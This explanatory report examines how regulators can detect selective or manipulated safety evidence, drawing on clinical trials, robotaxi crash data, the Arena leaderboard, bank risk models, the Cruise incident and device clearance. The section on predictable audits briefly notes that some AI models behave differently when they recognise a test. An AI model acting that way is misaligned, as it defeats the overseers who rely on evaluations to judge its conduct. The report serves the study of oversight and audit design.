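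Swanson, Johnston and Ross (2021), in *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*, repeated the comparison for 165 trials behind heart devices approved between 2005 and 2020. Journals had published 128 of them. They published 77% of the trials that FDA reviewers considered positive and eight of the ten they considered negative, so publication did not seem to depend on the result. But in all eight cases where an article's interpretation differed from the FDA reviewer's, the article's was more positive.

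However, ten negative trials are too few to rule out a moderate bias. Both studies also cover only FDA-approved devices, so they include no trials of devices that the FDA rejected or makers abandoned.

A shortage of bad results can also have an innocent explanation. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020), in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, used an American registry to follow drugs from fairly small phase II trials to the larger phase III trials on which approval mainly depends. Among company-sponsored trials, 46% of phase II results were statistically significant, compared with 71% in phase III. Companies might have concealed phase III failures, or they might have dropped unpromising drugs after phase II.

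To separate these explanations, Adda and colleagues estimated how a drug's phase II result affected its chance of going on to phase III, and used this to predict how many phase III results would be significant if companies had done nothing except drop weak drugs. The prediction left 3.4 points of a 21.9-point gap between the phases unexplained for the ten largest companies, and 18.4 of 25.8 points for smaller companies. It assumes that a drug will score about as well in phase III as a similar drug did in phase II. Larger trials could break that assumption by detecting the same benefit more reliably, but this would presumably affect large companies too. Smaller companies may therefore have concealed some of their poor results, though the method cannot identify which ones.

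### Vehicle developers that stopped

Several large developers of autonomous vehicles have shut down, and they left little from which anyone could calculate a crash rate.

| Developer | What happened | Main public data that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Killed a pedestrian in a 2018 test; sold its self-driving unit in 2020 | Federal investigation of the fatal crash; California test reports |
| Argo AI | Closed in 2022 when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it | California test reports; federal crash reports from 2021 |
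| Apple | Cancelled its car project in 2024 | California test reports |
| Cruise | Lost its California permits in 2023 after a car dragged a pedestrian; General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024 | Federal crash reports; California test reports |

Some of these companies stopped for reasons other than the danger of their cars. Argo AI, for example, ran out of willing investors. But only Waymo published adequate mileage, so the best available evidence about robotaxis is mostly about the company that lasted.

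Leaving out failed developers can mislead a regulator about how safe a newcomer will be. Suppose one developer drives 50 million miles with 1.3 crashes per million, while three others each drive 5 million miles with six crashes per million and then close. A regulator who looks only at the surviving company sees a rate of 1.3. Pooling all the miles gives 2.4, but the average across the four developers is 4.8. If the regulator knows nothing else about a fifth developer, 4.8 is the best of these estimates, because driving more miles doesn't make the survivor more representative of the next company.

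### Private tests of AI models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks AI models by asking users to vote between answers from two unnamed models. Its scores are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from wins and losses. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) showed that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before releasing one. They identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

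They tested the effect of repeated attempts by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them.

Arena correctly replied that the identical models' scores were within the expected statistical error, but that error lets a company gain from repeated attempts. The 95% intervals extended about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score just over 20 points too high on average.

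Estimates of the gain vary widely. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place, and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. The best-of-many formula gives those figures only if the versions' scores have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

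The size of the gain depends partly on whether the chosen version is really better or was only lucky. Choosing a better version is a sensible way to develop a product, but a lucky version's lead should disappear when new users vote, much as the incubated funds' advantage disappeared when they opened to the public. If the old votes stay in the average with equal weight, 3,000 new ones would cut Arena's 11 points to 5.5. Discarding the old votes would immediately remove the part of the lead that came from luck.

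Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena still lets companies test several unreleased versions of a model and shares the results with them privately. It labels a released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. That deals with much of the error in the released version's score, but outsiders still can't see how the other versions did. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and suggested a limit of three versions tested at once. For models that are already public, Arena won't stop a test once it has begun, and it publishes the score.

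### What silence should mean

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why a firm that stays silent should expect others to assume the worst. For example, five firms might have complication rates of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, and each might be able to prove its rate at no cost. If none of them discloses, a regulator will assume the average, 3%, so the firms at 1% and 2% gain by disclosing. Once they do, the average among the silent firms rises to 4%, so the firm at 3% discloses too, and then the firm at 4%. Only the firm at 5% stays silent, and the regulator can work out its rate.

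This reasoning fails if some firms have nothing to disclose. Suppose there are five more firms, which kept no records and have an average rate of 3%. Once the firms at 1%, 2% and 3% have disclosed, the average among the seven silent firms is 3.4%. The firm at 4% then does better by staying silent, because the regulator cannot tell it from a firm without records. Requiring every adopter to keep a record would prevent this. The reasoning can also fail if disclosure is expensive, or if the regulator cannot verify what firms disclose or isn't suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people withheld unfavourable information and many recipients were not sceptical enough about the gaps unless they got repeated feedback.

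### When a selected result is more informative

A regulator who knows how a firm selected a result can sometimes learn more from it than from a result chosen at random. Suppose a device's measured benefit at each hospital varies around its true benefit with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the firm reports the best of 20 hospitals. That result will be about 19 points too high on average, but its standard deviation will be only about 5 points. The regulator can subtract 19 points to get an estimate with roughly half the typical error of a result from one random hospital.

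Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, proved when this happens. Let F(x) be the chance that the random error in a result is below x. For a single reported result, the 2018 version by Di Tillio and colleagues shows that selecting from more attempts makes it more informative if

log(−log F(x))

is concave, meaning that it curves downwards, and less informative if it is convex. With normally distributed errors it is concave. With exponential errors, which include more extreme values, it is convex, and the best of 20 results varies about 26% more than a single one. For a distribution called the Gumbel, the expression is a straight line and selection makes no difference.

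This is not a good reason to accept selected data. In the hospital example, the average of all 20 results would have a typical error of only 2.2 points. The regulator also has to know the number of attempts. If it believes there were five when there were 20, it will overestimate the benefit by 7 points.

Selective reporting is especially damaging when harms are rare. Suppose a safe device causes complications in 0.2% of patients and a dangerous one in 1%. A trial of 300 patients has a 55% chance of seeing no complications with the safe device and a 5% chance with the dangerous one, so a clean trial is strong evidence of safety. If the firm runs 20 such trials and shows only the cleanest, it will almost certainly have a clean trial to show if the device is safe, but it will also have one 63% of the time if the device is dangerous. The clean trial then favours the safe device by about 1.6 to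 1, down from 11 to 1.

### Do evaluators discount enough?

In *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2019), Degan, Li and Xie tested how people respond when they know that someone may have selected the evidence. Each project consisted of two bins of 50 balls. Each bin was equally likely to contain only red balls, worth one point each, or only blue balls, worth nothing. One player, the researcher, chose a bin to open. The other, the evaluator, saw the colour of its balls and either approved the project and earned its value, or rejected it and kept a fixed sum.

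In the first part, the researcher chose which bin to open without knowing the color of either. A project whose open bin was red was worth 75 points on average, 50 for the open bin and 25 for the other. In the second part, the researcher could secretly look at one bin before choosing. A researcher who wants approval should open that bin if it is red and the other if it is blue. The evaluator then sees red unless both bins are blue, so a project whose open bin is red is worth only 66.7 points on average.

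When evaluators could keep 70 points by rejecting a project, they should have approved every project with a red bin in the first part and none in the second. They actually approved 51% of these projects in the first part and 46% in the second. The researchers had used the best strategy 84% of the time, so the evidence was selected, but the evaluators barely adjusted for it.

Some evaluators may have doubted that the researchers would be so strategic. Degan and colleagues therefore ran another session in which computers played the researchers and always used the best strategy. Approval fell further, from 65% to 46%, but was still far above zero. Each version had only 18 evaluators, who were students or other volunteers, not professional regulators. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on a regulator's general scepticism to correct for missing evidence.

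### Registering attempts and tracing the missing

A firm should register each attempt before it begins, with the planned number of patients or miles, the main outcome and the end date. Registration seems to help. In 2007 the United States passed a law on registering trials and reporting their results. Swanson and colleagues compared heart-device trials completed before and after it took effect, and found that the share registered rose from 50% to 98% and the share published from 58% to 85%. Other changes over the period may have contributed.

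The regulator should follow every registered adopter, including those that stop. It can require firms, as a condition of permission, to report their exposure and outcomes regularly to a body that will keep the data if they close. If Cruise had filed comparable mileage every month, people could still have calculated its crash rate after it closed. A firm that leaves should also have to report what happened up to its last day and explain why it stopped.

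Some outcomes will still be missing, but a regulator can calculate how much they could matter. If x of N registered cases had a certain outcome and m are missing, the true share must lie between

x/N and (x + m)/N

The lower bound assumes that none of the missing cases had the outcome, and the upper bound assumes that they all did. In Swanson and colleagues' data, a reader with only the published trials would know of 116 trials that FDA reviewers judged positive, and that 37 of the 165 trials were missing. The share of positive trials among all 165 would then be between 70% and 93%. In the FDA's records, the share was 91%.

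The gap between the lowest and highest possible rates of harm equals the share of cases that are missing. When the harm is rare, that gap can be larger than the recorded rate. If a registry has 1,000 implant patients, knows of 20 complications and has lost track of 50 patients, the complication rate could be anywhere from 2% to 7%. A regulator that would allow the implant only if the rate is below 4% cannot yet decide.

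The regulator can trace a random sample of 20 of the 50 missing patients rather than all of them. If one of the 20 had a complication, the 95% interval for the complication rate among the missing patients runs up to about 25%, or 12 of the 50. The overall rate is then unlikely to be above 3.2%. The sample should be random because the patients who are easiest to find may also be the healthiest, and the regulator should keep looking for those who do not answer the first letter.

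## Detecting a record made to look better than the truth

A firm that reports every attempt and follows every patient can still make its product look better than it is. It may turn away difficult cases, choose a flattering definition or end a trial when the results look good. A regulator can judge how hard to look for these methods from what the firm stands to gain.

### When a bad product is worth testing

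The simplest gamble needs no manipulation at all, because a firm with a worthless product may just get lucky. Let C be the cost of a trial, R the payoff from approval and α the chance that a worthless product passes. On average, the firm gains by applying whenever

αR > C

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a $10 million trial that a worthless drug has a 5% chance of passing. On average, the maker of such a drug loses $5 million by running the trial if approval is worth $100 million, but gains $40 million if approval is worth $1 billion. If there are 20 worthless drugs for every effective one, and the trial detects 80% of effective drugs, 56% of the drugs approved at the higher payoff would be worthless.

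Bates and colleagues repeated the calculation for simplified versions of the FDA's standards for drugs, with final trials that cost $50 million. Their figures imply these break-even points:

| Evidence required | Chance that a worthless drug passes | Payoff at which its maker breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Two trials, both significant | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial at a stricter level | 0.5% | $10 billion |
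| Two trials, at least one significant | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The FDA's decisions involve more judgement than any of these rules do, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial with a significant result and one without.

Makers are most tempted to run a trial and hope to pass by luck when their product only just falls short of the standard. Suppose a rule approves an implant after 300 patients without a complication. An implant with a true complication rate of 1% would pass 4.9% of the time, so if the trial costs $3 million, its maker profits on average when approval is worth more than $61 million. With a true rate of 2%, the chance of passing falls to 0.23%, and approval would have to be worth more than $1.3 billion.

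Early adoption can weaken this deterrent, because the firm's earnings during the trial offset the cost of running it. A robotaxi company may collect fares while it builds its record. If the fares cover its costs, including compensation for crashes, it loses no money by testing a fleet that it expects to fail.

### Tying the reward to the evidence

Bates and colleagues propose letting a firm earn more when its evidence is stronger. The regulator grants a licence that caps the firm's profit at f(Z), where Z is the result of the trial. It accepts any formula for the cap that satisfies

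E₀[f(Z)] ≤ C

where E₀ is the average over possible results if the product is worthless. The maker of a worthless product then cannot expect to recover the cost of the trial. Dividing the cap by C gives what statisticians call an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the product is worthless.

For example, an implant might be unacceptable if 1% of patients have complications and good if only 0.2% do. The e-value starts at 1. Each patient without a complication multiplies it by 0.998/0.99, and each complication multiplies it by 0.002/0.01, or 0.2. With 300 patients and no complications it reaches about 11, so a firm that spent $3 million could earn up to $34 million. A single complication among the 300 would lower that limit to under $7 million.

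Bates and colleagues proved that licences of this kind give the best worst-case result for a regulator that does not know how many applicants have worthless products. They also showed that a firm confident in its product would choose an all-or-nothing licence. This grants the full payoff if the chance of a worthless product producing such a good result is below C/R, the trial's cost divided by that payoff. For a $10 million trial, the threshold is 1% if the payoff is $1 billion and 20% if it is $50 million. A uniform 5% threshold is therefore too loose for very profitable products and needlessly strict for less profitable ones.

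The proposal requires a regulator that knows the costs and can limit profits, but the FDA caps neither prices nor profits. A transport regulator might approximate the proposal by limiting the number of vehicles.

In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a firm that also chooses the size of its trial and pays for each extra patient. They prove that a firm whose product is worse than the existing one will choose the smallest trial the regulator allows, because a larger one would cost more and be more likely to show that the product is worse. A very small trial is therefore suspicious when the firm could afford a larger one, and a regulator can prevent this tactic by requiring a minimum trial size.

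A product exactly as good as the existing one passes with probability α, whatever the size of its trial. Its maker breaks even at the threshold

α̂ = (c₀ + c·nₘᵢₙ) / R

where c₀ is the fixed cost, c the cost per patient and nₘᵢₙ the smallest trial allowed. Below α̂, only firms with better products apply, so making the test stricter still would keep out good products without preventing any false approvals. Hossain and colleagues estimate that α̂ is between 10% and 20% for a cancer drug with revenue of about $5 billion.

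That estimate probably makes a loose threshold look safer than it is. Its fixed costs, about $650 million for a typical cancer drug, include earlier research, which a firm has already paid for by the time it decides whether to run the final trial. If the fixed cost is instead the $50 million that Bates and colleagues use, the threshold for a $5 billion payoff is 1%.

A firm's decision to apply also provides some information. If the firm applies only when it expects the payoff R to cover the trial's cost C, its chance of approval must be at least C/R. The chance of a false approval is at most the threshold α, so the share of such a firm's approvals that are false cannot exceed αR/C. For a $10 million trial, a $1 billion payoff and a threshold of 0.1%, that limit is 10%. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, proved a tighter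 limit that also covers firms that dislike risk, which need better odds before they apply.

### Banks that measure their own risk

Large banks can use their own models to calculate how much they might lose on trades. One common measure is value at risk. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $50 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Rules introduced in the 1990s by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, required banks to hold capital in proportion to this figure, so a lower estimate of risk let them hold less.

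Supervisors check the estimates with a backtest. Each day the bank compares its trading result with the value at risk it had calculated, and any loss larger than that value counts as an exception. An accurate 99% model should average 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year. The number of exceptions determines a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement. The table gives the original multipliers from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) and the current ones from its *Internal models approach*.

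| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier in 1996 | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3.00 | 1.50 |
| Amber (originally yellow) | 5 to 9 | 3.40 to 3.85 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The current multipliers apply to a different measure, the average loss on the worst days, so they aren't directly comparable with the old ones. In the red zone, a supervisor can also stop the bank from using its model.

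The current rules make several tricks harder. Banks have to leave fees out of the results, because steady fee income could hide trading losses. They count exceptions once with their actual results and once with the results they would have had by keeping the previous evening's positions, and the higher count applies. A day with missing data counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its record by leaving out the figures for a bad day.

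A poor model can still pass. If losses exceed the reported value at risk with probability q each day, and the days are independent, the chance of staying in the green zone is

P(green) = Σ C(250, k) qᵏ (1 − q)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 0 to 4

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probabilities behind this table:

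| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should has a 44% chance of passing the year with fewer than five. Lowering the threshold to three would cut that chance to 12%, but 46% of accurate models would then fail.

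The penalties may also be too small to remove the incentive to understate risk. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank whose model covers 98% of days reports a value at risk about 12% too low. Under the 1996 multipliers, its average multiplier would be 3.32, compared with 3.05 for a bank with an accurate model. Because the higher multiplier applies to a lower value at risk, the bank's capital requirement would still be about 4% lower. This comparison omits the cost of an investigation, but also the delay before any penalty, which may be valuable to a bank that is short of capital now.

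### Do banks under-report when capital is scarce?

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested this with 16 commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. They had 497 observations, each covering one bank in one quarter. In simplified form, their equation is

exceptions(i,t+1) = β·equity(i,t) + λ(i) + δ(t) + ε(i,t)

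where equity is based on the bank's own funds as a share of its assets at the start of the quarter. As in the sandbox funding equation, λ and δ absorb lasting differences between banks, such as their skill at modelling, and shocks that affect every bank in a quarter. The researchers also controlled for each bank's size and profits.

The design is clever because taking bigger risks should not by itself produce more exceptions. A bank that doubles its bets should also double its reported value at risk, so its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in 100. If they exceed it more often, the bank's estimate was too low for the risks it took.

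When a bank's equity was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Banks also adjusted their reported risk less in response to past market volatility when they had less equity, which suggests they used their freedom over volatility assumptions to keep reported risk down.

One alternative explanation is that the banks that lost equity in the financial crisis also had bad models. To test it, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just inside the green zone. A bank already in the yellow zone has less to lose from further exceptions than one in the green zone, which has good reason to be careful. Banks with five exceptions may also have somewhat worse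 models than banks with four, but that difference would probably be gradual. The sample is only 16 banks, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Banks averaged 0.54 exceptions a quarter over the whole period, close to the 0.63 that an accurate model would produce, but the average rose from 0.09 in 2002 to 2006 to 1.52 in 2007 to 2009. A regulator who had looked only at the calm earlier years would have concluded the models were too cautious.

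Research on ordinary loans supports the same conclusion. In *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) used data on individual German loans to show that banks systematically under-reported risk once they could set capital requirements with their own models. Banks that gained more from under-reporting did more of it. In an earlier version of the paper, Behn and colleagues found that the models' predicted default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. On 10,000 loans, that would mean 50 to 100 more defaults than predicted.

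Defaults take time to appear, but a regulator can sometimes compare several firms' estimates of the same risk straight away. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied loan syndicates, in which several banks lend to one borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk than the others in the syndicate, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. Their estimates also explained loan prices less well. Prices are a useful check because a bank that understates a borrower's risk to its supervisor still wants to charge enough interest to cover the actual risk.

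### What Cruise's regulators saw

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met several regulators the next day. According to the California DMV, the staff showed it video that ended when the car first stopped, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

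Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video at meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. The staff had not described the dragging because they were relying on the video to show it. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging.

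The written record is clearer. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and three authorities later penalised the company:

- The California Public Utilities Commission fined it $112,500 for withholding information.
- NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024, along with extra reporting duties.
- Federal prosecutors charged it with submitting a false report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted doing so and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, in a deal that let it avoid trial if it met certain conditions.

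Cruise's fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company on which General Motors spent more than $10 billion. Losing its permits cost Cruise far more. If a firm expects to gain $50 million from hiding a failure and has a one in ten chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed $500 million to deter it. Regulators can seldom impose fines that large, so they may deter firms more effectively by raising the chance of detection or threatening to take away their permits.

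This crash would have counted as serious with or without the dragging, so the omission might not have changed Cruise's crash rate. But it hid what the car did after the impact, which a regulator needs to know to judge whether the software is safe. To keep companies from choosing where a clip ends, a regulator could require the original video and sensor data for a fixed period, say from 30 seconds before a crash until someone has switched the car off. Regulators that receive reports of the same crash should also compare them, and ask police and ambulance services for their reports.

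### Crash reports that outsiders cannot read

A regulator may receive full facts that outsiders cannot see. NHTSA has let companies claim confidentiality for the software version, the written description of a crash, and whether the car was within its operating domain. In the data NHTSA published in 2025, Tesla had withheld all three as confidential business information, including for its robotaxis, while Waymo had left its crash descriptions readable.

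Tesla has argued in court that releasing such details would harm it competitively. This redaction is lawful and does not prove that the crashes were Tesla's fault. But it would have prevented the IIHS researchers from repeating their work on Tesla's robotaxis, because their method relied on the crash descriptions. Outsiders also cannot tell whether crashes increased after an update without knowing which version each car was running.

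The redactions are easy to see in this case because the published file marks each redacted field. NHTSA could publish a standard summary, written by its staff, that gives the type of collision, the speeds and who hit whom. It could also give independent researchers the full text under a confidentiality agreement.

### Choosing easier cases

A firm can improve its average results without providing better care by treating only people who were likely to do well anyway. For example, if a transplant centre has 80 patients who each have a 95% chance of surviving and 20 who each have a 75% chance, its expected survival rate is 91%. If it stops treating the 20 sicker patients, its expected survival rate rises to 95%.

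American kidney transplant centres had a strong incentive to make their records look better than the truth. From 2007 to 2019, the federal Medicare agency flagged centres whose survival rates fell below a threshold. A flagged centre faced a demanding review and could lose its Medicare contract. In *Optimal Costly Oversight with Investment and Cream-Skimming*, Akin and Heumann cite studies showing that outcomes improved, particularly at weak centres. The studies also show that centres expecting sanctions removed high-risk patients from their waiting lists and rejected high-risk kidneys. Removal is more common for kidney patients than for patients who need a liver, because kidney patients can survive on dialysis.

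Akin and Heumann built a mathematical model of the regulator's choice. A centre can raise its survival rate by investing in care or by removing patients, and the regulator sees only the rate. In simplified form, the rate is

S(r, I) = [∫ s(φ, I) dφ] / (1 − r), for φ from r to 1

where φ ranks patients from sickest (0) to healthiest (1), s is a patient's chance of survival, I is the centre's investment and r is the share of patients it removes. Both r and I increase S, so the regulator cannot tell from the rate alone why a centre has improved.

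Even the best flagging policy in the model is too strict for weak centres, which remove patients to meet the standard, and too lenient for strong ones, which invest less than they should. The model is theoretical and does not estimate how many patients are affected, but it implies that no threshold would fully solve the problem.

The removals can be detected, because the patients selected for treatment become healthier on average and the waiting list shrinks faster than transplants and deaths can explain. A regulator that can see the waiting list should count the outcomes of everyone on it, including patients whom a centre later removed. It can also adjust for how ill patients were, ideally using an outside doctor's assessment. For robotaxis, the equivalent would be a log of the trips the company declined because of rain, roadworks or a difficult pick-up point.

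### Changing the definition

Sometimes a firm makes its record look better just by calculating it differently. In early 2012, an investment office at JPMorgan switched to a new value-at-risk model while it was building up a very large position in credit derivatives. When the bank went back to the old model in May, the office's average value at risk for the first quarter rose from $67 million to $129 million. The "London Whale" trades, as they became known, lost about $6.2 billion.

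A new definition often produces a sudden jump on the date of the change, which an auditor can see in a daily series but not in annual totals. The regulator can make the firm report figures under both definitions for a year. If the firm has kept the raw data, the auditor can also apply the new definition to earlier years.

Other choices are harder to spot because a firm makes them at the start. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found that banks' reported risk differed systematically with how they simulated losses, the holding period and how much past data they used. Banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. Since supervisors allowed the choice, there may be no false statement to find. A regulator could ask every bank to calculate the risk of the same imaginary portfolio, which would reveal which banks' methods consistently produce low estimates.

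### Stopping when the results look good

A firm that checks its results repeatedly and stops at the first good one is more likely to get a good result by luck. If it tests a worthless product at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of patients, the chance of at least one significant result rises from 5% to about 19%. Half of those results would favour the product, so the chance of a false success rises from 2.5% to nearly 10%, which roughly quadruples the expected payoff from a worthless product.

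A firm may have stopped a trial because the result looked favorable if the trial ended on an unusual date, with an unusual number of patients, just after the result became significant. An auditor with dated records of every patient can reconstruct what the firm would have seen at each point. The usual remedy is for the firm to register a fixed stopping rule before the trial begins. If it wants to check the results early, it can agree in advance to a few interim checks, with a stricter significance threshold at each.

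E-values offer another solution, because they remain valid however often the firm checks its data. If the product is worthless, the chance that its e-value ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. In the earlier implant example, the e-value reaches 20 after 373 patients without a complication, whereas a test of fixed length needs about 300. A firm that wants the freedom to stop at any time therefore needs about a quarter more patients, even if nothing goes wrong. Each complication means it needs another 200 patients without one. Bates and colleagues use e-values in a version of their licence that lets a firm add batches of patients and stop whenever it likes.

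### Audits that a firm can predict

Regulators cannot check every report, so a firm may behave well only when it expects an audit, just as some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated this problem over 12 rounds of reporting. In each round, the firm reports a share, such as the share of cases it handled correctly, and says how many cases the figure covers. If there is an audit, the auditor learns the true share and flags any gap larger than

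1.96 × √[m(1 − m)/n]

where m is the reported share and n the number of cases. For a reported share of 50%, the auditor tolerates a gap of 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100.

| Reporting tactic | Possible trace | Check that works in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 points to every report | The same gap at each audit | Any audit, with 1,000 cases |
| Add 5 points only when no audit is due | Figures that dip in audited rounds | Random audits with secret dates |
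| Add 5 points and cut the cases from 1,000 to 100 | A sudden fall in the number of cases | A minimum number of cases |
| Report the best of five estimates | Gaps that vary but usually favour the firm | Repeated audits |

If the firm knew the audit dates, it could report honestly on those dates and inflate the others, and none of the five audit policies ever caught it. Random dates did not help if the firm then learned them. When the auditor kept the dates secret, the firm had to inflate every report or guess the dates, and the auditor caught it in all 30 simulated runs with either approach.

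More frequent audits did not catch the firm that shrank its sample, because its 5-point exaggeration stayed within the wider tolerance each time. A minimum of 500 cases exposed it at the first audit, but that rule would also flag an honest firm that had few cases. A regulator could let small firms combine several periods to reach the minimum.

Burnat and Davidson simulate firms, so their results cannot show how often real firms use these tactics. The simulation also has no fines or profits, and its auditor always learns the truth. A real auditor may see only what the firm has kept, so random audits work best when the firm must store its raw data from the start in a form it cannot later alter.

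### Deceit and lawful optimisation

Cruise submitted a report that it later admitted was false. A bank that picks the most lenient permitted model, or a hospital that declines a risky patient, may have broken no rule, but the effect on its record can be just as large. A regulator does not need to prove bad intent before giving a figure less weight.

A regulator needs stronger evidence to punish a firm than to inspect it. Among 100 banks with accurate models, about 11 would have five or more exceptions in a typical year through bad luck alone. Begley and colleagues found that banks with little equity under-report on average, but their results cannot show that any particular bank did so deliberately. A regulator can use statistical patterns like these to decide which firms to inspect, then look for emails, earlier drafts and original data that show what the firm knew when it filed the report.

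The Basel Committee's 1996 framework has a sensible rule for doubtful cases. When a bank has five to nine exceptions, supervisors presume that its capital requirement should rise unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. Regulators could apply the same presumption to an early adopter if its sample shrinks or its definitions change without explanation. The adopter would keep its existing permission, but the doubtful period would not count towards wider use until an outsider had checked the raw data.

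Punishing one firm for a lawful choice is unlikely to stop others from making it. If many firms are exploiting the same freedom, the regulator should change the rule for all of them and recalculate their earlier figures under it, so that firms that reported more cautiously no longer look worse than their rivals.

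## Applying one record to other products, versions and places

Even a complete and honest record covers only one product, in one version, with one operator and one operating domain. The regulator's next decision usually concerns something else, such as a rival's implant, an updated program or a road the cars have not driven, so the regulator has to decide how far the old record applies. American device law has a written procedure for this, which makers use more than 2,000 times a year.

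### Borrowing another device's record

The procedure takes its name, 510(k), from a section of the law. About 98% of the devices that need FDA review before sale take this route, according to the lawyer Shapiro, in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*. Most of the rest need premarket approval, for which the maker must show that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right. A 510(k) applicant instead shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate device, one already legally on the American market. FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the steps:

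1. The maker names a predicate. It cannot use a device that the FDA has ordered off the market or that a court has found adulterated or misbranded, but it can use one that another maker has voluntarily recalled.
2. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use. A new group of patients, part of the body or setting can amount to a new use. For example, a tool cleared for destroying heart tissue needs a fresh review before its maker can sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, because that treatment requires a much more extensive pattern of burns.
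3. The FDA compares materials, design and energy source. If they differ significantly, it asks whether the difference raises "different questions of safety and effectiveness". Replacing a mechanical tool for dissecting embryos with a laser does, because heat could harm the embryo and nobody had to consider heat with the old tool.
4. If there are no such questions, the FDA looks for evidence that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. It starts with the written description and bench tests, moves to animal studies if those are not enough, and asks for clinical data last. In 2014 its main device office was asking for clinical data in fewer than 10% of submissions.

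A cleared device can then become a predicate for later devices. The oldest predicates were on sale before May 1976, when Congress first required this kind of review, and many never had to be proven safe. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* found that one mesh from before 1976 had 183 descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and the FDA's public files contained no clinical data for any of them.

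*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how small changes in material, power source or site of use can accumulate over repeated clearances. If each device has a complication rate that is a fraction d higher than its predecessor's, the rate after n steps is

rₙ = r₀(1 + d)ⁿ

Suppose the original implant causes complications in 2% of patients, and each successor's rate is a tenth higher than its predecessor's. A comparison of the first two devices, with 1,000 patients on each, should find about 20 complications and 22, a difference too small to tell from chance. By the tenth successor the rate is 5.2%, and comparing that device with the original should find about 52 complications against 20, a difference unlikely to be chance. A regulator can therefore catch creep by comparing each new device with both its immediate predicate and the most recent ancestor that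 has a good record of its own.

Pai (2021) notes in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* that it can quickly become difficult to work out how a device's equivalence was established.

### Metal-on-metal hips

An artificial hip has a ball that turns in a cup. In many designs the cup has a plastic lining, but in a metal-on-metal hip both surfaces are metal. The FDA cleared one of these, Biomet's M2a system, in December 2004. The summary released with the clearance lists both non-clinical and clinical testing as "None provided" (FDA, 2004).

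DePuy's ASR XL hip followed in July 2008. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the hip's ancestry through 95 earlier devices. Makers could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones, so a new hip could combine a cup from one ancestor with a head from another even if no patient had ever received the two together.

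The Australian registry's warning about ASR implants was already a year old by then, and DePuy recalled them two years later.

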